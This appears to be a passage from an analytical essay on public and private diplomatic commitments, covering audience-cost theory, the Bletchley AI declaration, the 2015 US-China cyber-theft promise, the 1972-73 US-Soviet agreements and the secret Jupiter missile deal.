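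Both readings are partly right, about different parts of the text. The sentence about catastrophic harm seems to be more than a platitude. Chinese state media did not play it down for readers at home and abroad. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) reported that the signatories believed AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity", which is stronger than what they had written. An empty phrase should also have been easy to repeat, yet none of the later summit texts contains it. Perhaps some government objected or the hosts expected an objection, and people don't usually object to platitudes. But the later hosts may simply have wanted to talk about something else.

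There is also some evidence that Chinese experts believed it. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation a few days before the summit. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than the declaration contained. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared Yao's paper in advance, either because they shared the worry or because discussing safety would buy China time to catch up. Either motive would also explain why China signed the declaration, so the signature doesn't show which one Beijing had.

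The critics have the better case on control and on the promises. The phrase "issues of control" was vague enough for governments with quite different fears to accept, and the only countries that later spelled out what it meant did so without China. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued at the time that the United States and China could still cooperate on a narrow common interest, as Washington and Moscow had in 1968 over the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty specified what each signatory must not do, and the Bletchley countries never agreed on any such prohibitions.

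## Officials, voters and the cost of breaking a public promise

The Bletchley Declaration doesn't prohibit the countries that agreed to it from doing anything, so it would be hard to accuse any of them of breaking it. Other declarations contain commitments a government could break, such as the Geneva promise not to seek military superiority. If Reagan and Gorbachev had made that promise only in private, a breach would have mattered to the two of them and a few aides. Because they published it, officials might read it as an instruction, voters and legislators might punish a leader for ignoring it, and foreign governments could quote it back.

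### Officials

A leader can't easily share a private assurance with the officials who would have to act on it, because it won't stay private once a whole ministry knows. A published statement reaches war planners, speechwriters and budget officials on the same day, and they can cite it in arguments with each other. An official who wants to cancel a weapon can ask how it fits with what the president signed, and the weapon's defenders have to respond.

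It is harder to show that officials change their plans as a result. American nuclear planners work from secret presidential guidance, and Reagan's guidance of October 1981 required the United States to be able to prevail in a nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev declared at Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won, but the guidance stayed in force for another twelve years, until Bill Clinton replaced it in November 1997. Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, told reporters that the new directive dropped the aim of winning a prolonged nuclear war.

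When a declaration and an order conflict, an officer follows the order. A leader who wants a declaration to guide his officials therefore has to write it into their orders, and foreigners usually can't see whether he has.

### Fearon's argument about voters

Voters can see less than officials, but they can remove a leader. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built a theory of international crises on this power. A leader who escalates a public confrontation and then backs down faces a domestic political penalty that he would have avoided by giving way at the start. Fearon called this penalty an *audience cost* and assumed that it grows as the confrontation goes on.

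Suppose a government demands that a rival leave an island. The government loses 2 if it gives up the island. If it goes to war, it loses 1 under a determined leader and 5 under a reluctant one. The rival doesn't know which kind of leader it faces.

- *He makes the threat privately.* If the rival stays put, a reluctant leader backs down and loses the 2 he would have lost anyway. Bluffing costs him nothing, so both kinds of leader make the threat and the rival learns nothing from it.
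- *He makes it publicly, with an audience cost of 2.* A reluctant leader who backs down now loses 4. Bluffing is worth it only if the rival gives way more than half the time. Some reluctant leaders will therefore stay quiet, and a leader who does make the threat is more likely to be determined.
- *He makes it publicly, with an audience cost of 4.* Backing down now costs 6, which is worse than war. Even a reluctant leader would fight, because he has tied his own hands.

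The third case is dangerous if both sides do it. In *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), the historian Marc Trachtenberg, the theory's best-known critic, points out that the theory supports opposite predictions. Democracies might avoid wars more easily because rivals believe their threats, or they might get into more wars because they dig in to gain an advantage.

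For a promise of restraint to hold, the leader must lose more by breaking it than he gains by pushing ahead. In the game between North and South, a penalty of slightly more than 1 was enough to make a tempted government keep its promise. In practice, then, such promises depend on whether real audiences impose large enough penalties.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) had more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he said American forces would push the invaders back, then did nothing. The invaders won in both, so the only difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

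Tomz also varied the circumstances, such as the invader's motives and whether American interests were at stake. The president lost approval for backing down under a wide range of conditions, and lost more at higher levels of escalation. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence, which are the reasons the theory predicts.

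Survey respondents read directly about the broken threat, however, and newspaper readers may not. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard raise this doubt, among others, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). Tomz also did not measure what a president would lose by carrying out the threat. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that a penalty for backing down makes a threat credible only if the penalty is large compared with what the president would lose by going to war.

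Snyder and Borghard looked for the effect in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, for four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that would commit them and leave themselves ways out.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement.
- Voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian rivals don't follow the other side's domestic politics in the way the theory requires.

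The most convincing case would be one where the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and voters then punished him for not going ahead. Snyder and Borghard couldn't find a clear example. They treat the 1956 Suez crisis, in which Britain issued an ultimatum and later withdrew, as a case where the public didn't punish a democratic leader for backing down. Prime Minister Anthony Eden did resign in January 1957, but he cited ill health.

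Leaders can also explain a retreat. Reagan's government backed away from a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. In a survey experiment that Snyder and Borghard describe, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can cite new information.

Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 study of great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, that their opponents ignore it when they do, and that other factors better explain who gives way. In the 2014 forum he added the case of Kennedy's Vietnam policy. Kennedy talked publicly as if he would not let South Vietnam fall, but Trachtenberg concluded that he never considered himself bound to prevent it, whatever that required. The four commentators largely agreed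 that the theory explains little about Vietnam, though one, Richard Betts, was only "half convinced" that Kennedy would have accepted defeat.

The best reply to Trachtenberg is *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012). Trachtenberg's first point, that leaders keep their threats vague, assumes the audience costs he doubts, because leaders would have no reason to avoid clear threats unless they expected to be punished for breaking them. It also conflicts with his second point, that opponents ignore such commitments, since they would be foolish to ignore a commitment that leaders work so hard to avoid. In one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the German foreign minister Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco in 1911, and his government suffered heavy political damage at home when it accepted less.

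This is a fair point about leaders' fears, but it doesn't establish how large the costs are. If leaders correctly foresee the costs, they avoid the largest ones, so nobody observes them. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz compared audience costs to "dark matter" for this reason. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) instead estimates them from the pattern of disputes, assuming that leaders look ahead. It concludes that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because its rivals expect it to stand firm, but also discourage others from challenging it. It finds that the second effect is larger, so higher costs everywhere would mean more peace. These results depend on how accurately the model represents leaders' thinking.

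#### Autocracies

Fearon suggested that democracies can make more credible threats because their leaders answer to voters. Slantchev notes that this was a working hypothesis and that the formal model doesn't include types of government. Trachtenberg's cases include autocratic Russia in 1878, when nationalist feeling made it hard for the government to offer concessions.

Later statistical work on military disputes found that democracies are no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. A dictator can fear his generals or his party as much as a president fears voters, if these elites can act together against him and foreigners can see that they can. China's leaders may also let crowds protest against a foreign country, which makes a later compromise riskier for the leaders and lets the other side see that risk. Personal dictatorships, where nobody can safely organise against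 the ruler, are worse at generating audience costs.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that without a free press the public has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. The 2018 estimates find that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders affect audience costs, as well as the type of government. Protests can show how Chinese citizens feel about Japan, but they are much less likely to reveal that the Chinese government has broken a promise about hacking or nuclear command.

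### From threats to promises of restraint

Nearly all this evidence is about threats made during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard observe that scholars generally treat promises differently and have written little about commitments that leaders make long before a crisis. The findings apply only partly to a declaration like Geneva's.

One difference is that a president who abandons a threat keeps his country out of a war, which will relieve many voters, while a president who breaks a promise of restraint builds a weapon or starts a fight. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) argued that experiments like Tomz's mix two reactions, dislike of inconsistency and dislike of belligerence. When a president doesn't carry out a threat, some of the disapproval is for having made it. When he breaks a promise of restraint, voters who dislike belligerence have both reasons to disapprove of the breach, though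 voters who wanted the weapon all along may approve.

Jack Levy and three colleagues tested how voters react when a president breaks a public commitment about using force in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). Some respondents read about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops, and others read about one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Both presidents lost support for their inconsistency, but the one who failed to carry out a threat lost more. So voters seem to care about a broken promise of restraint, though less than the results on threats would suggest.

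Work on cooperative agreements gives mixed results. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe how scholars extended Fearon's argument from military crises to other international commitments, including environmental ones, reasoning that citizens punish governments that break them. In an experiment they cite, by Stephen Chaudoin, people with no firm opinion on trade objected when a leader broke a trade agreement, while people with strong opinions mostly judged the policy itself. Few voters have strong opinions about nuclear command systems, so they might object more to a broken promise about them, if they noticed it.

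The larger problem is that voters may not notice a breach. Everyone can see whether a president who threatened war has gone to war, but a government could hand part of its launch procedure to software years before the public learned of it, if it ever did. Electoral punishment would also matter little once a government had fought the nuclear war that "must never be fought". Voters could only punish the steps that lead towards such a war, and the leaders' sentence does not name any. The vague wording that helps rivals to agree therefore also makes it harder for voters to establish a breach. The other half of the Geneva paragraph, "they will not seek to achieve military superiority", was more useful in this respect, although each side could still claim that it was only catching up.

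No published survey experiment appears to have tested a joint declaration itself, though one would be easy to design. Every respondent would read that the president had broken the same promise, but different groups would read that he had made it alone, made it jointly with a rival leader, or made it privately before a journalist revealed it. If he lost more support for breaking the joint promise than the solo one, joint drafting would matter to voters as well as to the two governments. Until someone runs the experiment, the idea that voters treat a joint declaration as more binding than a speech is a guess.

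### Other governments

Foreign governments remember whether leaders keep their word. In *War Public References and Survey Experiments*, Trager cites evidence, consistent with earlier work by Anne Sartori, that concern for a reputation for honesty abroad may do more to make leaders' firm statements credible than domestic audience costs. This explanation fits promises better than Fearon's audience-cost mechanism, because breaking any kind of commitment damages a leader's reputation for honesty, and an autocrat can lose that reputation as easily as a president.

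During a visit to Washington in September 2015, Xi Jinping said publicly that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it had been building artificial islands. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes American officials as surprised by the remark and unsure what he meant, but they sought to build on it at once. China later put missiles and other weapons there. On the fifth anniversary of the remark, the State Department published a statement quoting it and accusing Beijing of breaking it. Quoting Xi did not get the missiles removed, but it let Washington criticise China in his own words, which it could not have done openly if he had said them only in private.

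### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Xi made a more precise promise on the same visit, when he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its own companies an advantage. This is the best case for measuring the effect of such a promise, because security companies were counting Chinese break-ins before and after it.

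The two governments did not sign a joint text on hacking. According to Pacific Forum (2016), the visit's only joint document was about climate change. Officials negotiated common wording on hacking in intense talks beforehand, and each side then published it in its own summary. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Tale of Two Documents* found the two summaries close on hacking and far apart on strategic questions. One item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also states a general rule that "states should not" misappropriate trade secrets through hacking.

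The promise still allowed spying for military or political purposes, so the same break-in could be permitted or forbidden depending on how the hackers used the files. A government kept its promise as long as it did not "knowingly" support a theft, which left room for theft by contractors. The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cyber incidents, and to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year to review the answers.

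#### The threat before the promise

Washington had been raising the pressure for more than a year. *Redline Drawn*, a study by the American security company FireEye, lists the steps (FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016)):

- In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking.
- In August 2014 it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of military aircraft designs.
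- In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers.
- In August and September 2015 the press reported that his government was preparing sanctions against Chinese people and companies.

About a week before Xi arrived, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service. When he announced the agreement, he still threatened to sanction Chinese hackers who continued (Spetalnick and Martina 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). So the penalty for breaking the promise was to come from the United States, not from Chinese voters, who could not have known whether their government was keeping it.

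#### What FireEye counted

From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) reports that FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that break-ins by China-based groups fell by 90% over the last two years of the period.

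The decline in Chinese cyber-espionage began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced their agreement, which weakens the case that the agreement caused it. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that FireEye saw the change as part of a wider effort by Xi, and that American intelligence officials largely agreed. SecurityWeek reported a sharper drop just before the two leaders met, and low levels from then on. After the agreement there were about ten operations a month, and then fewer, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016).

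Break-ins continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups repeatedly get into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

FireEye's monthly chart counts "active" break-ins, so one that lasted half a year presumably appears six times. That would explain why the chart shows about ten a month after the agreement, although 262 over three and a half years averages only about six. With this way of counting, part of the decline could come from companies finding intruders sooner. FireEye also sees mostly its own customers, and skilled hackers may have learned to hide. Its director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune that it was hard to know whether the remaining intruders worked for the state or had commercial motives, but that the company no longer saw data theft "at such a volume as before" (Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016)).

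#### Promise, pressure or reorganisation

Xi was also reorganising China's military, the People's Liberation Army, during these years. From 2012 he ran an anti-corruption campaign whose targets included officers who used state resources for their own ends. In February 2014 he took charge of a new committee on internet security, and on 31 December 2015 he moved military hacking into a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye expected these changes to lead to fewer scattered units and less unauthorised hacking.

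| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Fewer break-ins from September 2015, mainly at American companies | The decline began over a year earlier and extended to 25 other countries |
| Indictments and the sanctions threat | A decline from May 2014, steeper as sanctions came closer, mainly at American companies | The dates fit well, but the decline elsewhere does not |
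| Military reform | A general decline, with fewer groups and better organised spying afterwards | The decline was general, but the biggest reform came after most of it |

The threat of sanctions fits the timing best. The first indictment came just as the decline began, and the sharper drop came when sanctions looked close. But an American threat doesn't easily explain why Chinese groups also broke into fewer companies in other countries. Military reform explains that more easily, and public exposure, which FireEye also mentions, could have affected every target too. FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of these causes and did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

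The promise probably did little to start the decline, which began before Xi made it, but it may have helped to keep the numbers low. It made clear to Beijing exactly which kind of hacking would bring sanctions, and it let Obama withhold them without appearing to give in. A secret assurance would also have made the limits clear to Beijing, but Obama would have appeared to give in, because American companies and members of Congress wanted to see something in return.

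FireEye found no coordinated change among the groups that were still active. Each seemed to adjust its methods to its own mission and to public exposure. If officials had treated their leader's promise as an order, the groups would probably have changed more uniformly, unless the order went only to those that stopped.

#### The promise breaks down

The lull in Chinese hacking did not last. In November 2017 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men from a security firm in Guangzhou for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Prosecutors said the thefts had continued into 2017, but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering them. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China was still supporting theft from American companies' networks, and the finding became part of the case for tariffs. In November 2018 Rob Joyce,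 a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that the agreement had markedly reduced Chinese hacking but that China was now well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, a hacking group that it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. They had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to many victims at once. Prosecutors brought similar cases against hackers linked to the ministry in 2020 and 2021. Several of these campaigns had begun before 2015, so the indictments are partly evidence that hacking had continued undetected while FireEye's figures fell. The change from military hackers to the ministry's also suggests that reform had moved some of the work elsewhere.

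The collapse probably happened because the threat of sanctions weakened after Obama left office and because hackers had become better organised and harder to catch. A government that already faces tariffs does have less to fear from sanctions, but the thefts in the 2017 case came before any tariffs.

China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015, and the G20 countries adopted one in November. When the United States announced the APT10 charges, the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking broke China's promises to Britain and the G20. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also issued statements. The Chinese foreign ministry denied the accusations and told Washington to withdraw the charges.

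## Public words that hide disagreement, and private promises that worked

Jeremy Hunt could accuse China of breaking its promise on hacking because Britain and China had agreed which kind of theft the promise covered. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union published promises about restraint and nuclear war without agreeing on what those promises covered. Four months after they signed the second set, each was citing it against the other. A decade earlier, John F. Kennedy had made and kept a private promise to Moscow that his officials denied for years.

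### The Basic Principles of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed twelve principles in Moscow on 29 May 1972, which the American Presidency Project publishes as *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America*. In the first, they based their countries' relations on "peaceful coexistence". In the second, they promised restraint and recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with it. They also promised to recognise each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality".

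The text was very public. Four days later, the two ambassadors to the United Nations sent it to the Security Council under both their names (Malik and Bush (1972), in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*).

But the two governments had hardly bargained over the wording in 1972. According to American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia article *Superpower Diplomacy*, Moscow drafted the principles and Washington accepted them without significant changes. The Soviet side therefore had little chance to find out what the Americans objected to, whereas at Geneva in 1985 each side learned something from the clauses the other struck out.

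"Peaceful coexistence" was an old Soviet term for a contest between capitalism and communism without war between the great powers. It left Moscow free to support revolutionary movements abroad. In February 1973 Georgy Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for American studies, told Soviet readers that the document set out legal principles for the US-Soviet relationship. He presented it as an American turn away from "military superiority" (Arbatov, in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later compared the principles to a map of a road "that no one was forced to travel".

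### The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war

Brezhnev also wanted the two countries to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger saw two dangers. Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army, and China might conclude that Washington had given Moscow a free hand to attack it. A note of September 1972 sets out these objections. The Office of the Historian published it as *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), but it evidently states Nixon's position. It warns against any hint that the two powers would run the world together or were ruling out nuclear war only between themselves.

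Kissinger spent months rewriting the Soviet proposal, with secret help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow. In the Soviet draft the two countries "solemnly agree to remove the danger of nuclear war", but in the version they signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, removing the danger is "an objective of their policies". The Soviet draft excluded nuclear war "between them", and the Americans extended this to war between either of them and other countries.

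The Federation of American Scientists (1973) reproduces the final agreement. Its main clauses were:

- *Article II:* each side will refrain from threatening or using force against the other, its allies or other countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security".
- *Article IV:* if there seems to be a risk of nuclear war, the two will "immediately enter into urgent consultations".
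- *Article VI:* nothing in the agreement affects the right of self-defence or obligations to allies.

Five weeks before the signing, Kissinger met Chinese diplomats secretly in the White House and gave them the Soviet draft and an American version with comments. The CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) contains both texts. He said he wanted to gain time and to oblige Moscow to consult Washington before any military action. If Moscow attacked without consulting, the United States would have a legal basis for acting with China. The written comments list, as an American objective, being able to treat a Soviet violation as a breach that would justify acting against Moscow.

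Kissinger was talking to people who feared a deal at their expense, so he had good reason to describe the agreement as a trap for Moscow. But the changes to the draft fit his description. The United States had therefore told a third country about a use for the text that it had presumably not mentioned to Moscow.

#### A hole for a truck

On the day of the signing, reporters tried to find out what the agreement covered. One asked whether the two governments had agreed only on the desirability of motherhood. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had not thought that invading Czechoslovakia endangered peace, and that the Americans had thought the same about North Vietnam, and asked whether the phrase about "circumstances" left a hole big enough for a truck. Kissinger (1973), in *News Conference by Henry Kissinger (22 June 1973)*, replied that a country looking for an excuse to go to war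 would find one, and asked people not to read the text like "sharp lawyers".

He called the agreement a "formal obligation" in his opening remarks, but when asked later why it was not a treaty that the Senate could debate, he called it "a general statement of policy". He declined to say how it would apply to the Middle East. Kleiman, an American journalist, reported that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, had said, "It does not mean a hell of a lot."

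The table shows how each side seems to have understood the main phrases. Much of it is inference from what officials wrote and did, because neither government published an interpretation.

| Phrase | American reading | Soviet reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful coexistence" (1972) | Restraint everywhere, including in regional conflicts | No war between the two, while the contest between their systems goes on |
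| No "unilateral advantage" (1972) | Moscow should not exploit conflicts in other regions | Washington should not shut Moscow out of other regions |
| No force that endangers peace (1973) | Moscow may not attack China | The two powers will avoid fighting each other |
| "Urgent consultations" (1973) | Moscow must talk before it acts | The two powers will manage crises together |

### The October war

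Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Moscow had enough warning to fly its advisers' families home, but it did not consult Washington. It could argue that Article IV applied only where there was a risk of nuclear war, and an Arab attack on Israel did not obviously create one.

Kissinger flew to Moscow and negotiated a ceasefire, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. Israel kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. Declassified documents show that Kissinger had given Israel what the National Security Archive calls a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire. Egyptian President Anwar Sadat then asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce it. His exact aims are hard to establish. Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East in the White House at the time, points out that the Arab records are less complete than the American and Israeli ones.

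At 10 p.m. on 24 October the White House received a message from Brezhnev proposing that the two countries respond to the crisis together. He wrote, "Let us implement this understanding on a concrete case" (Brezhnev (1973), in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*), and warned that if Nixon refused, the Soviet Union might have to act alone.

Kissinger and a small group of officials put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on the third of five alert levels. Accounts differ on Nixon's role. The Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes his memoirs, in which he recalls telling his chief of staff to plan "a firm reaction" to a thinly veiled threat. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises an article according to which Nixon was reportedly indisposed and Kissinger called the meeting.

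Nixon's reply warned Brezhnev that sending troops alone would violate the 1972 principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement. Soviet officials preparing the next message proposed asking Nixon to explain the alert under Article IV. Each side was right under its own reading of the agreement, since Washington thought it barred Moscow from sending troops on its own and Moscow thought it obliged Washington to talk before raising a nuclear alert.

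The article that Russia Matters summarises uses Soviet documents to argue that Brezhnev handled the crisis badly and was not trying to undercut the Americans. If so, he may have sincerely believed that the two countries had agreed to act jointly.

The crisis passed within days. Sadat withdrew his request, and the UN sent a force without American or Soviet troops. Brezhnev sent no troops, though he told Nixon on 25 October that about 70 Soviet "representatives" had gone to Egypt to observe the ceasefire. The two leaders stayed in touch throughout, as Article IV required, but the agreement deserves little credit for this. The Americans had predicted in their comments on the draft that in such a danger consultations "would no doubt occur in any event". Nixon assured Moscow on 27 October, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, that he still held to "the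 principle of joint cooperation".

#### The quarrels that followed

The two governments kept using the agreement for opposite purposes. Washington had shaped it partly to protect China. After the signing, Soviet diplomats approached the British about it, apparently hoping that other countries would join, and the head of the American arms control agency warned Kissinger that Moscow might be trying to isolate Beijing (Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*).

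Brezhnev did not think he had got what he originally wanted. At Vladivostok in November 1974, he asked the new president, Gerald Ford, for a treaty in which neither country would use nuclear weapons against the other or anyone else. Ford asked whether this would cover tactical as well as strategic weapons, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). Their communiqué still reaffirmed the "fundamental joint decisions" of recent years (Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*), but this settled nothing because each side was reaffirming its own reading of them.

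A year later Soviet aircraft and Cuban soldiers helped one side win power in Angola. Many Americans saw this as the kind of advantage Moscow had renounced, and Ford stopped using the word "détente". The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* criticized Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, for apparently accepting "the Soviet version" of it. Moscow also had a complaint, because Kissinger had kept it out of most of the Middle East diplomacy after the war while Egypt moved into the American camp.

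The phrase was still in use after the policy ended. In November 1985 two of Reagan's advisers drafted a memo, now in the Reagan Library, that blamed the failures of the 1970s on Moscow's "unrelenting pursuit of unilateral advantage". Memories of those failures help explain why American officials were wary of new Soviet "principles" before the Geneva summit.

### Common words, separate meanings

In both cases the two governments had common knowledge of the words but not of what the words required, because they understood them differently. The danger is that each government finds its own reading of the published text obvious and assumes that the other has agreed to it.

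The game between North and South shows why this can be worse than no text. Suppose North reads a joint declaration as forbidding a new weapon, and South reads it as allowing one. North doesn't build the weapon, confident that South won't either. South expects North to build it, so it builds its own. North then gets −6, the worst result in the game, instead of the 0 it would have got if both had distrusted each other from the start. North thinks South has cheated, and South can't understand why North is angry.

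North could protect itself by noticing the ambiguity. It needs to be at least 75% sure that South will hold back, so a 30% chance that South reads the text differently should stop it from relying on the text. But people are bad at noticing such differences, as the players in the canteen game were. Officials who have spent a year on a text may be worse at it, because they already know what they meant by it.

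The example simplifies the history. Kissinger knew that Moscow might read the agreement differently, and neither country disarmed because of it. The agreement was most likely to mislead people who had only the public text, including American voters who had heard their government call it a landmark. The phrase "human control" over nuclear weapons carries the same risk today, since Washington and Beijing may have different stages of a launch in mind.

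#### An open disagreement in January 1985

Ambiguous words do less harm if both sides admit the ambiguity. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in late 1983. On 7 and 8 January 1985, George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, negotiated in Geneva for more than 14 hours about resuming talks. Moscow wanted to stop SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, and Washington refused to bargain it away.

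They agreed on negotiations about space weapons, long-range missiles and intermediate-range missiles, with all the questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The Los Angeles Times' *Full-Scale Arms Talks to Resume* noted that the wording closely resembled Gromyko's statement on arriving in Geneva. It could mean that there would be no missile cuts without limits on SDI, which was the Soviet view, or only that the negotiators would discuss the subjects together.

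The two sides disagreed about it in public the same night. The Soviet spokesman repeatedly stressed the link between space and nuclear weapons. Shultz said it remained to be seen whether they could reach agreement on one subject without the others. A senior American official answered "No" when asked whether Washington would accept limits on SDI research.

By October, Moscow was accusing Washington of violating the January text. The American arms control agency prepared answers to the charge in a paper and added, for officials only, that the January wording was "designed to 'paper over' substantive differences".

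The Shultz–Gromyko statement left a disagreement unresolved, but it was useful because negotiators were back at the table in March 1985. Neither government was fooled, since each had heard the other's interpretation within hours, and their disagreement was common knowledge. They still spent a year or more trading accusations about what Shultz and Gromyko had meant, and this ended only when Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from SDI in 1987.

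### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, first offered to remove them if Kennedy promised not to invade the island. On 27 October, in a message broadcast on Moscow radio, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

The United States had only 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and they were already out of date. But if Kennedy gave them up under a public threat, his critics would say he had yielded to blackmail, and other NATO countries might wonder which of their weapons he would trade next. On the evening of October 27, 1962, he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy said the missiles would be gone in four or five months, provided that Moscow never mentioned the promise. Only a handful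 of the president's advisers knew about the offer.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. When Dobrynin then brought a letter recording the promise about Turkey, Robert Kennedy handed it back, because he did not want a document that might surface one day. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, about six months after the promise.

The promise's influence on Khrushchev's decision to retreat is uncertain. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet records that he had already decided to retreat when Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the promise made the retreat easier to accept but did not cause it. It still settled a demand that Khrushchev had made publicly and that Kennedy could not have met publicly.

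### When secrecy is efficient

In Fearon's theory, leaders have a reason to threaten publicly because a public threat is harder to abandon. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the leader who receives the threat also has an audience of voters, generals or rivals, who may punish him for giving way. A public threat is more credible, but it also makes it harder for him to comply. In Kurizaki's crisis model, a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

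A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a government loses 8 if it refuses a demand and the other side goes to war, and nothing if the other side backs down. Giving way costs it 3 in private. In public it costs 5, because its own people are angry. If p is the probability that the other side would fight, refusing costs 8p on average. The government should therefore give way:

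- to a private threat if p is above 3/8, or 37.5%;
- to a public threat if p is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

The government would yield to a private threat that it only half believes, but not to a public threat that it thinks 60% likely to be carried out. Making a threat public helps only if it adds more to the threat's credibility than to what the government would lose by yielding.

Kurizaki's historical case is the Alaska–Canada border dispute. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt let the British government know privately that he was ready to settle it by force if a tribunal did not rule for the United States. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the three Americans. London could present the outcome as a legal ruling, which would have been much harder after a public ultimatum. The Canadians suspected a political deal anyway and were furious.

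Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarizes Kurizaki as arguing that leaders may make threats privately to avoid arousing the public in the threatened country. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans in which both public and private threats made people think a country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats had only a slightly larger effect. This supports Kurizaki's argument, since leaders would lose little credibility by keeping a threat private. But the respondents were ordinary citizens, and governments may judge threats differently.

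The model fits the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in an unexpected way, because the concession needed hiding more than the threat did. Khrushchev publicly demanded that the US remove its missiles from Turkey, which made it politically harder for Kennedy to agree, so he agreed in private. A secret concession works only if the side receiving it doesn't need its own people to know about it, and Khrushchev needed his to know.

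Leaders can also make a concession public without including it in a joint statement. At Camp David in 1959, Khrushchev agreed to suspend a deadline he had set for talks on Berlin. The two governments left this out of their joint statement. President Eisenhower mentioned it at a press conference the next day, and Khrushchev confirmed it in Moscow the day after that (U.S. State Department, *United States-Soviet Summit Meetings, 1955-1979*, 1985). The concession became public, but Khrushchev did not have to put his name to a document withdrawing the deadline.

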